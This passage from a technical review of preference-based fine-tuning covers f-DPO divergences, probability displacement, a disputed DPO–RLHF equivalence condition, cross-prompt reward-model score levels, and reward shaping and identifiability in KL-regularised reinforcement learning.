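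In practice, the fit also differs between divergences. Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Alignment accuracy, apparently the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, was 67.2 per cent for reverse KL, 66.8 for Jensen-Shannon and 54.3 for forward KL. Forward KL produced the most diverse output. Ideal training would give all three the same accuracy, so the gap of about 13 points between reverse and forward KL probably comes from limited data and incomplete optimisation rather than from a limit on the rewards forward KL can express.

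The policy also depends on the reference. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus weighted by α. The normaliser cancels as before, and the implicit reward becomes α log π, with no reference policy. For finitely many responses, this is equivalent to using a uniform reference. With α = 1, the running example's comparisons give the policy (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) instead of (0.806, 0.178, 0.016).

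They use this derivation to explain SimPO, a popular method that trains without a reference policy. SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length and subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the two results. They stress that neither change follows from the entropy objective. With the length division, each equivalence class still has exactly one member of the required form, so the method can fit comparisons just as well, but the fitted policy no longer maximises the entropy objective. A loss can therefore represent every reward class even if its minimiser does not solve the reinforcement learning problem.

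### Responses outside the dataset

The f-DPO loss mentions only responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues show how much this leaves open by changing the objective. Let S_x be the set of responses to prompt x that appear in the dataset, and apply the penalty to those alone:

E_π[r(x,y)] − β Σ_{y in S_x} π_ref(y|x) f(ρ(y)).

For any f that permits direct training, which in the usual cases means that its slope at zero is −∞, they prove that this objective leads to the same f-DPO loss as the original one. This is because moving probability between two responses in S_x has the same effect on both objectives. At the optimum of either objective, the difference between the rewards of y_w and y_l must therefore equal β[f'(ρ(y_w)) − f'(ρ(y_l))], and the loss contains only this difference.

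The new objective has no penalty outside S_x, so its optimal policy gives probability there only to the responses with the highest reward. A developer who minimises the loss therefore can't tell from it whether the penalty constrains the resulting policy everywhere or only on the dataset.

Suppose annotators in the running example compare only B with C. The loss then depends on the policy only through ρ(B)/ρ(C), and is minimised when this ratio is e², or about 7.39. All four policies below have this ratio, so they have the same loss. Each maximises a different objective, with β = 1 throughout.

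| Policy for A, B, C | Penalty applies to | Choice of f | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.806, 0.178, 0.016) | All responses | u log u | 1 |
| (0.956, 0.041, 0.004) | B and C | u log u | 1 |
| (0.880, 0.110, 0.010) | B and C | u log u − u + 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.917, 0.083) | B and C | u log u | −3 |

Comparisons that included A would remove this ambiguity. But any realistic dataset covers only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible responses, so the policy's probabilities for the rest depend on how the network generalises.

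### Falling probabilities

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the one annotators preferred. Pipano and colleagues call this probability displacement and connect it to the objective with the partial penalty. Suppose f has its unique minimum at some c between 0 and 1, and some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. They prove that every optimal policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. If a response in the dataset had more than this, moving some of its probability to the response outside would reduce the penalty without reducing the expected reward.

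For f(u) = u log u, the minimum is at 1/e, so the probabilities fall to at most 37 per cent of their reference values. For mixed chi-squared, the bound is 57 per cent. Pipano and colleagues call a penalty displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or higher, and recommend choosing an f with this property.

The theorem is correct, but the test can give different results for the same loss. Adding k(u − 1) to f moves its minimum without changing the f-DPO loss, because k cancels from f'(ρ(y_w)) − f'(ρ(y_l)). For example, u log u − u + 1 gives the same KL divergence and DPO loss as u log u, but it passes the test because its minimum is at 1. For reverse KL, we can choose k to place the minimum at any positive number, so the factor of 1/e comes from the choice of f rather than from DPO itself.

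Displacement isn't always a fault. In the running example, B beats C but is worse than A, and the true optimum under the full penalty lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.178. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* points out that a pairwise label can't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, so a fall in the preferred response's probability may be good or bad. Displacement is a concern because the comparisons don't determine where the lost probability goes.

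Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO, the f-DPO loss for their nonconvex function ½(log u)². They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with β = 0.01 for every method, and updated only a small set of added weights. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

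| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | Mixed chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

DPO deteriorated badly with further training, but SquaredPO did not. The probabilities of preferred summaries still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries whose probabilities fell in the first pass, 99.63 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. With a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, and a different dataset, the figures were 35.57 and 1.64 per cent. After one pass, SquaredPO scored almost the same as DPO on two general benchmarks.

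The shape of f' probably explains much of this. With β = 0.01, DPO needs log-ratios that differ by 100 to produce a reward gap of 1, so the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. SquaredPO's f', (log u)/u, falls much more steeply as u approaches zero, so it produces the same gap if the preferred response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one drops to 3.4 per cent of its own. Pipano and colleagues describe this as a β that rises automatically as a response becomes less likely.

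At the same nominal β, SquaredPO therefore restrains falling probabilities far more strongly. Its win rate stayed within about one point of 50 per cent, which suggests that the model's summaries improved very little. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so they think the results may understate its potential. But a larger β might also have prevented DPO's decline. The experiment shows that SquaredPO is stable in a setting where DPO isn't, but not whether it beats a well-tuned DPO.

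### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang and colleagues challenge the equivalence itself. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. Writing δ for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), the optimal policy satisfies

δ* = δ_ref + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

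If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ* is negative even though the reward gap is positive. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation fails in such cases.

The equation is right, but the derivation doesn't use the sign of δ*. DPO replaces the reward gap with β(δ* − δ_ref), and the two are equal by the equation above whether δ* is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds regardless of the sign, but say that their condition concerns the equivalence of the objectives.

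Their argument for that claim takes a pair that violates the condition and shifts the RLHF-optimal policy slightly towards y_w. They calculate that the DPO loss falls, and conclude that the RLHF optimum can't be the DPO optimum. But the calculation treats y_w as the winner of every comparison of that pair. Under Bradley-Terry, y_l sometimes wins. If p is the probability that annotators prefer y_w and d is the implicit reward gap β(δ − δ_ref), the expected loss on the pair is

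−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

For a pair of responses, let d be the policy's implicit reward gap and p the Bradley–Terry probability that the first response is preferred. The derivative of the expected DPO loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero exactly when d equals the true reward gap. The RLHF-optimal policy meets this condition for every pair, so it minimises the expected DPO loss.

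Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1. The RLHF-optimal policy gives it 0.232, so it produces the worse response most of the time and violates the condition. Its expected DPO loss is 0.582, the lowest possible, while a policy that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of 0.696. If the better response instead won every comparison in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy's loss would be 0.313 and the equal-probability policy's would be 0.105. The loss would keep falling as the better response's probability approached 1.

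The proof also doesn't depend on the pair violating the condition. The same shift towards y_w lowers the one-sided loss for every pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition, where the RLHF optimum minimises the loss by the other half of the theorem. A separately trained reward model would also learn an unlimited reward gap from one-sided labels. Maximising that reward under a KL penalty would then push the policy towards always giving y_w, as DPO does. RLHF and DPO appear to disagree because RLHF is given the true reward and DPO is given a distorted sample of it.

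A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that a model produces preferred responses more often than rejected ones, as Yang and colleagues point out. Both DPO and KL-regularised RLHF raise a response's probability relative to the reference policy. To make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, a developer has to change the objective, the reference policy or β.

They report that 45.5 per cent of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of misalignment. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.7, but much of that spread probably reflects response length, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and is usually much lower for longer responses. The average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators with that gap would choose almost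 at random, so the rewards in this calculation were probably not on the log-odds scale that DPO assumes.

### What happens during training

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO training could stall while the model still favours the rejected response, because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the implicit reward gap grows. This can happen in practice, but it doesn't change the minimum of the loss. For a pair with δ_ref = −47 and β = 0.1, the weight falls from ½ at the start to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. By that point, the implicit reward already predicts a 99 per cent preference for y_w, and a separate reward model with the same gap would put the same small weight on the pair.

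Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an extra margin from the implicit reward gap, so that training has to separate each pair further. To create poor reference policies, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then trained on the remaining comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, the length-corrected win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent for DPO and 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent for CPO. With the ordinary reference policy, the difference was much smaller, with 25.1 per cent for DPO and 26.6 per cent for CPO.

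These results suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. They don't test whether DPO and RLHF differ, because none of the comparisons includes a model trained with a reward model and a KL penalty. RLHF would also start from the damaged reference, and the KL penalty would discourage it from moving away.

DPO and two-stage RLHF give different results on finite data, for a reason unrelated to the sign of δ*. Suppose the only record for the running example is one comparison in which A beat B. The policy (0.001, 10⁻⁹, 0.999) has a DPO loss of about two in a million at β = 1, although it almost always gives C, the worst response. The loss does not penalise this. Two-stage RLHF would generate C during training, score it with the reward model and count its high density ratio towards the KL penalty. The score for C would be an extrapolation and might be wrong, but the penalty would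 still limit how far the policy could move towards C.

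## Scores compared across different prompts

A reward shift that depends only on the prompt makes no difference in KL-regularised training or best-of-n selection, because the competing responses all answer the same prompt. It matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, for instance to build a fine-tuning dataset.

Suppose A and B answer one prompt and have true rewards of 1 and 0, while D and E answer another and have true rewards of 3 and 2. Annotators compare A with B and D with E, and prefer the better response in each pair 73 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly can still be off by the same amount c on both D and E, whatever the value of c. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses.

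| Shift c | Scores of A and B | Scores of D and E | Kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | D and E | 2.5 |
| −2.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | A and D | 2 |
| −4 | 1, 0 | −1, −2 | A and B | 0.5 |

All three sets of scores rank A above B and D above E, and lead to the same optimal policies. A shift can't put E ahead of D, so it changes only how many responses each prompt contributes. It can also change these numbers when a developer accepts every response above one fixed score. It doesn't affect a comparison of two language models on the same prompts, because both models' average scores move by the same amount.

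### A test of pooled selection

Common benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, check only whether a model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a protocol that tests pooled selection directly. The evaluator supplies a pool of responses, their scores, quality labels from another source and the number of responses to keep. The protocol keeps the highest-scoring responses and reports their average label. It reports ranking accuracy within prompts separately.

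It also divides the shortfall from the best possible selection into two parts. The allocation headroom is the improvement available from changing how many responses are kept from each prompt, while leaving the model's ranking within each prompt unchanged. The ordering headroom is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from wrong rankings within prompts. In the last row of the table above, the allocation headroom is 2 and the ordering headroom is 0. A prompt-only shift can change only the allocation headroom.

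Most of the experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset with up to four responses per prompt, in which one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. About a quarter of the variation in ratings is between prompts, so a good filter should take more responses from some prompts than from others.

### Training with and without prompt means

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on these ratings with three versions of a squared-error loss. Let r_j be the model's score for response j, h_j its rating and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. For the n responses to one prompt, the average squared error is

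(1/n) Σ_j (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar denotes the average over the prompt's responses. A prompt-only shift leaves the first term unchanged, because it moves every error and their average equally. Only the second term, which compares the average score with the average rating, determines the level.

The "correct" version uses both terms. The "permuted" version replaces h̄ with the average rating of a different prompt, to test whether any target for the mean would help. The "omitted" version drops the second term. For each version, they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts, using five random seeds and keeping everything else the same. They then kept the top 30 per cent of responses to 1,123 held-out prompts.

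| Parameters | Prompt-mean target | Average rating of kept responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.202 | 0.742 |

Random selection gives an average rating of 2.850, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.808. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct targets raise the average rating by 0.118 points over the omitted version, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.072 to 0.160. This adds almost a third to the improvement over random selection. The gain is positive for every seed at both model sizes.

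The omitted version ranks responses within prompts slightly more accurately (0.761 against 0.753), so a developer who chose between the two models on a standard benchmark would probably pick the worse filter. The difference is small, but it makes better within-prompt ranking an unlikely explanation for the other version's gain.

A second experiment included Bradley-Terry training. The models learned from 6,667 pairs in HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and then selected from HelpSteer responses. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on the correct targets kept a set of responses 0.180 points better than the set kept by the model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. When the same two models instead chose the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, and its interval included zero. Most of the advantage seems to come from comparing scores across prompts.

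A judge's scores can agree well with reference labels across prompts and still lead to poor choices between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a language model that scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice. Coarse scores contributed to this, since 67 per cent of pairs were tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 per cent.

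### Subtracting prompt means

If comparisons leave the level of the scores undetermined, one could remove it by subtracting each prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the references' average score from each candidate's score. This preserves all rankings within prompts. The table shows its effect on the top 30 per cent.

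| Reward model | Trained on | Share of kept set replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3 | Comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
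| DPA-Mistral | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

Every interval for the change excludes zero. With raw scores, the kept sets average between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The subtraction therefore removes about three-quarters of the benefit of filtering for the worst-affected model. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

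The subtraction fails because it makes the score measure how far a response beats other answers to its own prompt, and a mediocre response can easily score high when those reference answers are poor. The centred filter took fewer responses from prompts with highly rated candidates and more from prompts with badly rated ones.

The result mostly held on other tasks. On tasks where a program can check whether a response followed the instructions, subtracting the means lowered the share of kept responses that followed them by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it reduced coverage of the key facts for five of the six models, though one of those reductions was too small to distinguish from zero.

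Raw scores are still far from ideal. On HelpSteer, their allocation headroom is 0.36 to 0.48 points, about ten times their ordering headroom. The allocation headroom probably overstates what a better reward model could gain, because a single annotator's rating is noisy and the best possible selection benefits from ratings that are high by chance. Several corrections to the scores, including a regression with separate weights for the reference mean and the centred score, did not clearly outperform the raw scores on held-out prompts.

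It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose one training set using raw scores and a rather different one using centred scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Judges found no difference between the two trained models. But neither won more than 51 per cent of comparisons with the model before DPO, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

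### Levels that the loss doesn't determine

Three of the six reward models were trained only on comparisons, and subtracting prompt means harmed them at least about as much as the other three. Their scores therefore contain useful information about differences between prompts, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not reward it.

A linear reward model can rank responses across prompts even if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts. Suppose it learns from comparisons at many prompts that each factual error lowers the score by one point. If the responses to one prompt contain zero and one errors, and the responses to another contain three and four, their scores are 0, −1, −3 and −4. The first prompt's responses score higher because the model uses the same weight for errors at every prompt. Comparisons within prompts can't determine the weight of a feature of the prompt alone, such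 as its topic. If that weight starts at zero, training never changes it, so the useful difference in level between the prompts comes from how the model generalises.

In a large network, features of the prompt and the response interact, so the argument is only suggestive. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a fine-tuned language model towards a single scale. They add that some responses, such as refusals, may receive low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point. They describe both ideas as speculation.

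Their experiments show that the level is at least partly predictable from the prompt. They used five language models to sample 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and scored the responses with reward models trained on comparisons. They then predicted each prompt's average score with a linear function of a numerical representation of the prompt. For one reward model, this function explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.

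However, a predictable level isn't necessarily accurate. A reward model that added five points to every coding question would have a very predictable level but would be a bad filter. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also use their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward. This works well, but a prompt-only shift can't affect the choice, because all the candidate models answer the same prompt and their predictions rise equally. The losses from subtracting prompt means are better evidence that the level reflects quality.

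Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also investigated why a reward model's average score for a prompt correlates with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, but fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and rescored the same responses. The correlation therefore depends on reading each response together with its prompt, not on the style of the response alone.

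Part of the level is probably error. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly varies between prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the six models' scores. Most of the released models tested also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings did not clearly differ with prompt length.

### Ratings and satisfaction labels

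To determine the level, developers need data whose fit changes when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount, such as ratings of individual responses. Suppose annotators rate A, B, D and E at 1, 0, 3 and 2. A model that matches these ratings except for a shift of −4 at the second prompt has a squared error of 16 on each of D and E, but the same Bradley-Terry loss as the correct model.

Ratings fix the level of scores for each prompt only as annotators perceive it, and only if annotators use the scale the same way for every prompt. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, but their ratings imply different amounts of variation in quality between prompts. The datasets differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedures, and it isn't possible to tell which of these explains the discrepancy.

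Users' reactions are another source of absolute labels. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models on real conversations by treating the user's next message as a judgement of the previous response. A language model sorted these messages into five levels of satisfaction. After removing neutral cases, they had 186,000 responses with labels from 1, for explicit rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. Their model predicts the probabilities that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is

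r(x,y) = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3),

which is the expected label. Shifting the scores at one prompt would require different probabilities and so a worse fit to the labels.

Peng and colleagues compared 948 held-out responses across conversations, measuring how often one that pleased its user scored higher than one that didn't. Their model did much better than models trained on comparisons, but the test favoured it because the test labels came from essentially the same procedure as its training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 8-billion-parameter version to filter HelpSteer, the kept responses had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models. Score levels learned from one group's satisfaction may not match another group's ratings.

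Satisfaction can also differ systematically from quality. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, which makes good answers to those prompts look worse. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels. The correction raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent on benchmark items where refusing was the better response, but lowered it from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent on items where the model should answer.

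### Two thresholds for a mean and a variance

An even simpler absolute label records whether a response is good enough. If the size and shape of the noise in these judgements are known, one threshold is enough to determine the reward's absolute level. For example, if the noise is standard logistic, a response that passes a threshold τ with probability q has reward τ + log(q/(1 − q)).

One threshold isn't enough for the reward models that Fang and colleagues study, which learn a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response. The preference probability in these models is

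P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As we saw, comparisons leave the scale of such a reward undetermined as well as its level. Fang and colleagues state this for a shift and a scale factor that are the same for all prompts. But because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, both can differ from prompt to prompt.

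This makes pooled selection harder. If A and B have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, annotators prefer A 76 per cent of the time. Means of 3 and 0 with standard deviations of 3 give the same probability. A developer who knew the average reward at every prompt still couldn't tell from the comparisons whether A was 0.5 or 1.5 above its prompt's average. With fewer than four responses to a prompt, there is usually even more ambiguity, because there are fewer preference probabilities than unknown quantities.

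Labels at two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ remove all of it. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that annotators judge the response to be above each threshold. Under the model, q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s). Since Φ is strictly increasing, each probability corresponds to exactly one value z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k), and

r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives τ₂ − τ₁ = s(z₁ − z₂). The left-hand side and s are both positive, so z₁ − z₂ is positive too. Dividing by it gives a unique s, and the first equation then gives a unique r.

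For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 2. If a response passes the first threshold 84.1 per cent of the time and the second threshold 15.9 per cent of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so s = 1 and r = 1. With only the first threshold, we would know that r = s but not their value.

The proof doesn't use comparisons, so in principle threshold labels are sufficient by themselves. In practice, the choice of thresholds affects how much data is needed. If the estimate of q₂ in the example is one percentage point too high, the estimated standard deviation is about 2 per cent too large. With thresholds of 0 and 0.2, the same error would make it about 21 per cent too large, because z₁ and z₂ would be almost equal. Very low or very high thresholds are also uninformative, since nearly all responses would pass or nearly all would fail.

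Fang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a model trained with both thresholds recovers the true means and standard deviations, while one trained only on comparisons doesn't. On real data, adding threshold labels to a 3-billion-parameter model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent, depending on the source of the labels. However, RewardBench and the paper's best-of-n tests compare responses to the same prompt, so these results don't show that scores can be compared across prompts.

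A further difficulty is that some of the labels came from a Skywork reward model. Skywork models learn from comparisons, which don't determine the level of their scores, and applying thresholds to those scores passes that level on to the new model. A fixed reward model also gives a response the same label every time, so the true q₁ and q₂ are 0 or 1 and the formulas for r and s don't apply. The learned standard deviation then probably measures in part how hard the label is to predict, not how much people disagree. Labels from several human annotators per response would avoid both problems.

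## Rewards given token by token

A prompt-only shift does no harm in training because the policy has no influence over which prompt it receives. In a problem with several steps, however, earlier choices determine later states, so a bonus that depends only on the state can change the optimal policy. The policy can choose actions that lead to states with larger bonuses.

In each state s, the policy takes an action a with probability π(a|s), receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s', which may be random. The penalty compares π with π_ref at every state along the way, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The objective becomes

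J(π) = E_π Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t,a_t) − β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) ].

Suppose the model writes the three responses of the running example one token at a time. Response A is the single token u, B is v followed by b, and C is v followed by c. The reference policy gives u and v a probability of 0.5 each. After v, it gives b a probability of 0.6 and c 0.4, so the three responses keep their reference probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reward comes with the last token: 1 for u, 0 for b and −2 for c. With β = γ = 1, the optimal policy over whole responses is still (0.806, 0.178, 0.016).

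If we now add 3 to the reward of any token that follows v, the optimal policy still picks b over c 92 per cent of the time after v. But the total rewards of the three responses become 1, 3 and 1, and the optimal policy becomes (0.171, 0.760, 0.069). Subtracting 3 from the reward for v itself cancels the effect. The totals return to 1, 0 and −2, and the original policy is optimal again.

### Potential shaping

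Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn when the real reward comes rarely. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary addition can change the optimal policy. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of additions that cannot:

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that equals zero once the task has ended. In the example, Φ is −3 after v and zero elsewhere, which subtracts 3 from the reward for v and adds 3 to the rewards for b and c.

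The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path of T steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The last potential is zero if the task has ended. If the task never ends, its discounted value vanishes in the limit when γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't choose the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Shaping doesn't change the penalty, which depends only on the policies. The optimum therefore stays the same under reverse KL or any other divergence applied at each step.

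The end condition is easy to violate. If training cuts responses off at a length limit and Φ is not zero there, the leftover term rewards some truncated responses more than others.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent can't raise its total by going round in a loop, because the discounted sum of shaping rewards reduces to the same boundary term for every policy. The individual steps can still all carry positive shaping rewards, so the paper corrects the explanation, sometimes given for this result, that looping earns none.

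Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: if a change to the reward preserves the optimal policies for every environment and every original reward, it must be potential shaping, possibly combined with a positive rescaling. In one fixed environment without a penalty, many other changes also preserve the optimal policies, since they only need to leave the best action in each state unchanged.

### The soft Bellman equations

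With a KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies three equations, which Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. In the notation used here, they are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')],

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of state s, both after subtracting future penalties. V is zero once the task has ended. At each state, the policy has the same form as in the single-step problem, with Q in place of the reward and exp(V/β) in place of the normaliser.

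In the running example, V after v is log(0.6 + 0.4e^(−2)) = −0.424. This is the value of choosing v, and the value of choosing u is 1. V at the prompt is therefore 0.522, which equals β log Z from the single-step calculation. The policy gives u a probability of 0.5·exp(1 − 0.522) = 0.806, as expected.

The equations give a second proof of the invariance. If Q and V solve them for the reward r, then Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s) solve them for the shaped reward. The policy depends only on Q − V, so Φ cancels and the policy is unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) writes out this argument for an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference policy.

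### What the optimal policy determines

Taking logarithms in the last equation and substituting for Q gives

r(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

An observer who knows π*, π_ref, β, γ and the transition probabilities can calculate everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that in entropy-regularised problems, any function of the state can serve as V for a policy that gives every action positive probability. Each choice of V corresponds to exactly one reward for which that policy is optimal.

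If two rewards have the same optimal policy, subtracting their equations shows that the rewards differ by exactly a shaping term, with Φ equal to the difference between their value functions. Two rewards therefore share an optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. In a single-step problem the next state is always terminal, so only −Φ(x) remains, which is the prompt-only shift.

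Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities at each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined.

Econometricians knew this earlier. They infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as a bus company's decisions about when to replace engines, and assume that a random Gumbel error affects each choice. Kang proves that their model makes the same predictions as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning and credits the identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Econometricians usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for example by specifying the cost of a new engine. This determines V and hence every other reward, but these rewards are only as accurate as the value assumed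 for the anchor.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend these identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to general Borel spaces, which include continuous states and actions. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. However, this error measure ignores directions in which the loss is flat. Any error that amounts to potential shaping lies in such a direction, so more demonstrations need not reduce it.

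The result applies only to states the policy can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations do not constrain the reward of unreachable transitions at all. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives positive probability to every action that π_ref allows, so a transition is unreachable only if π_ref or the environment rules it out. With a finite number of demonstrations, the rewards in rarely visited states are almost as uncertain.

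### Two discount factors or two environments

A high probability for an action may reflect its immediate reward or the states it leads to. Observing optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors can distinguish the two explanations.

In the running example, suppose an observer knows the optimal policies at γ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Either policy's behaviour after v shows that b's reward is 2 higher than c's, but not what either reward is. At the prompt, the value of u exceeds the value of v by r(u) − r(v) − γV, where V is the value after v. The policies give this difference as 1.424 at γ = 1 and 1.212 at γ = 0.5. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.5V = −0.212, so V = −0.424. It follows that b's reward is 0, c's is −2, and u's is 1 higher than v's. The observer can now distinguish the original reward from the version that lowers v's reward by 3 and adds it back later.

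Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem for problems that never end. Let one environment have discount γ and average next-state values E, and let the other have γ̃ and Ẽ. If

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to one constant added everywhere. With two functions to solve for, there are 2n unknowns and nk equations, so the condition usually holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state.

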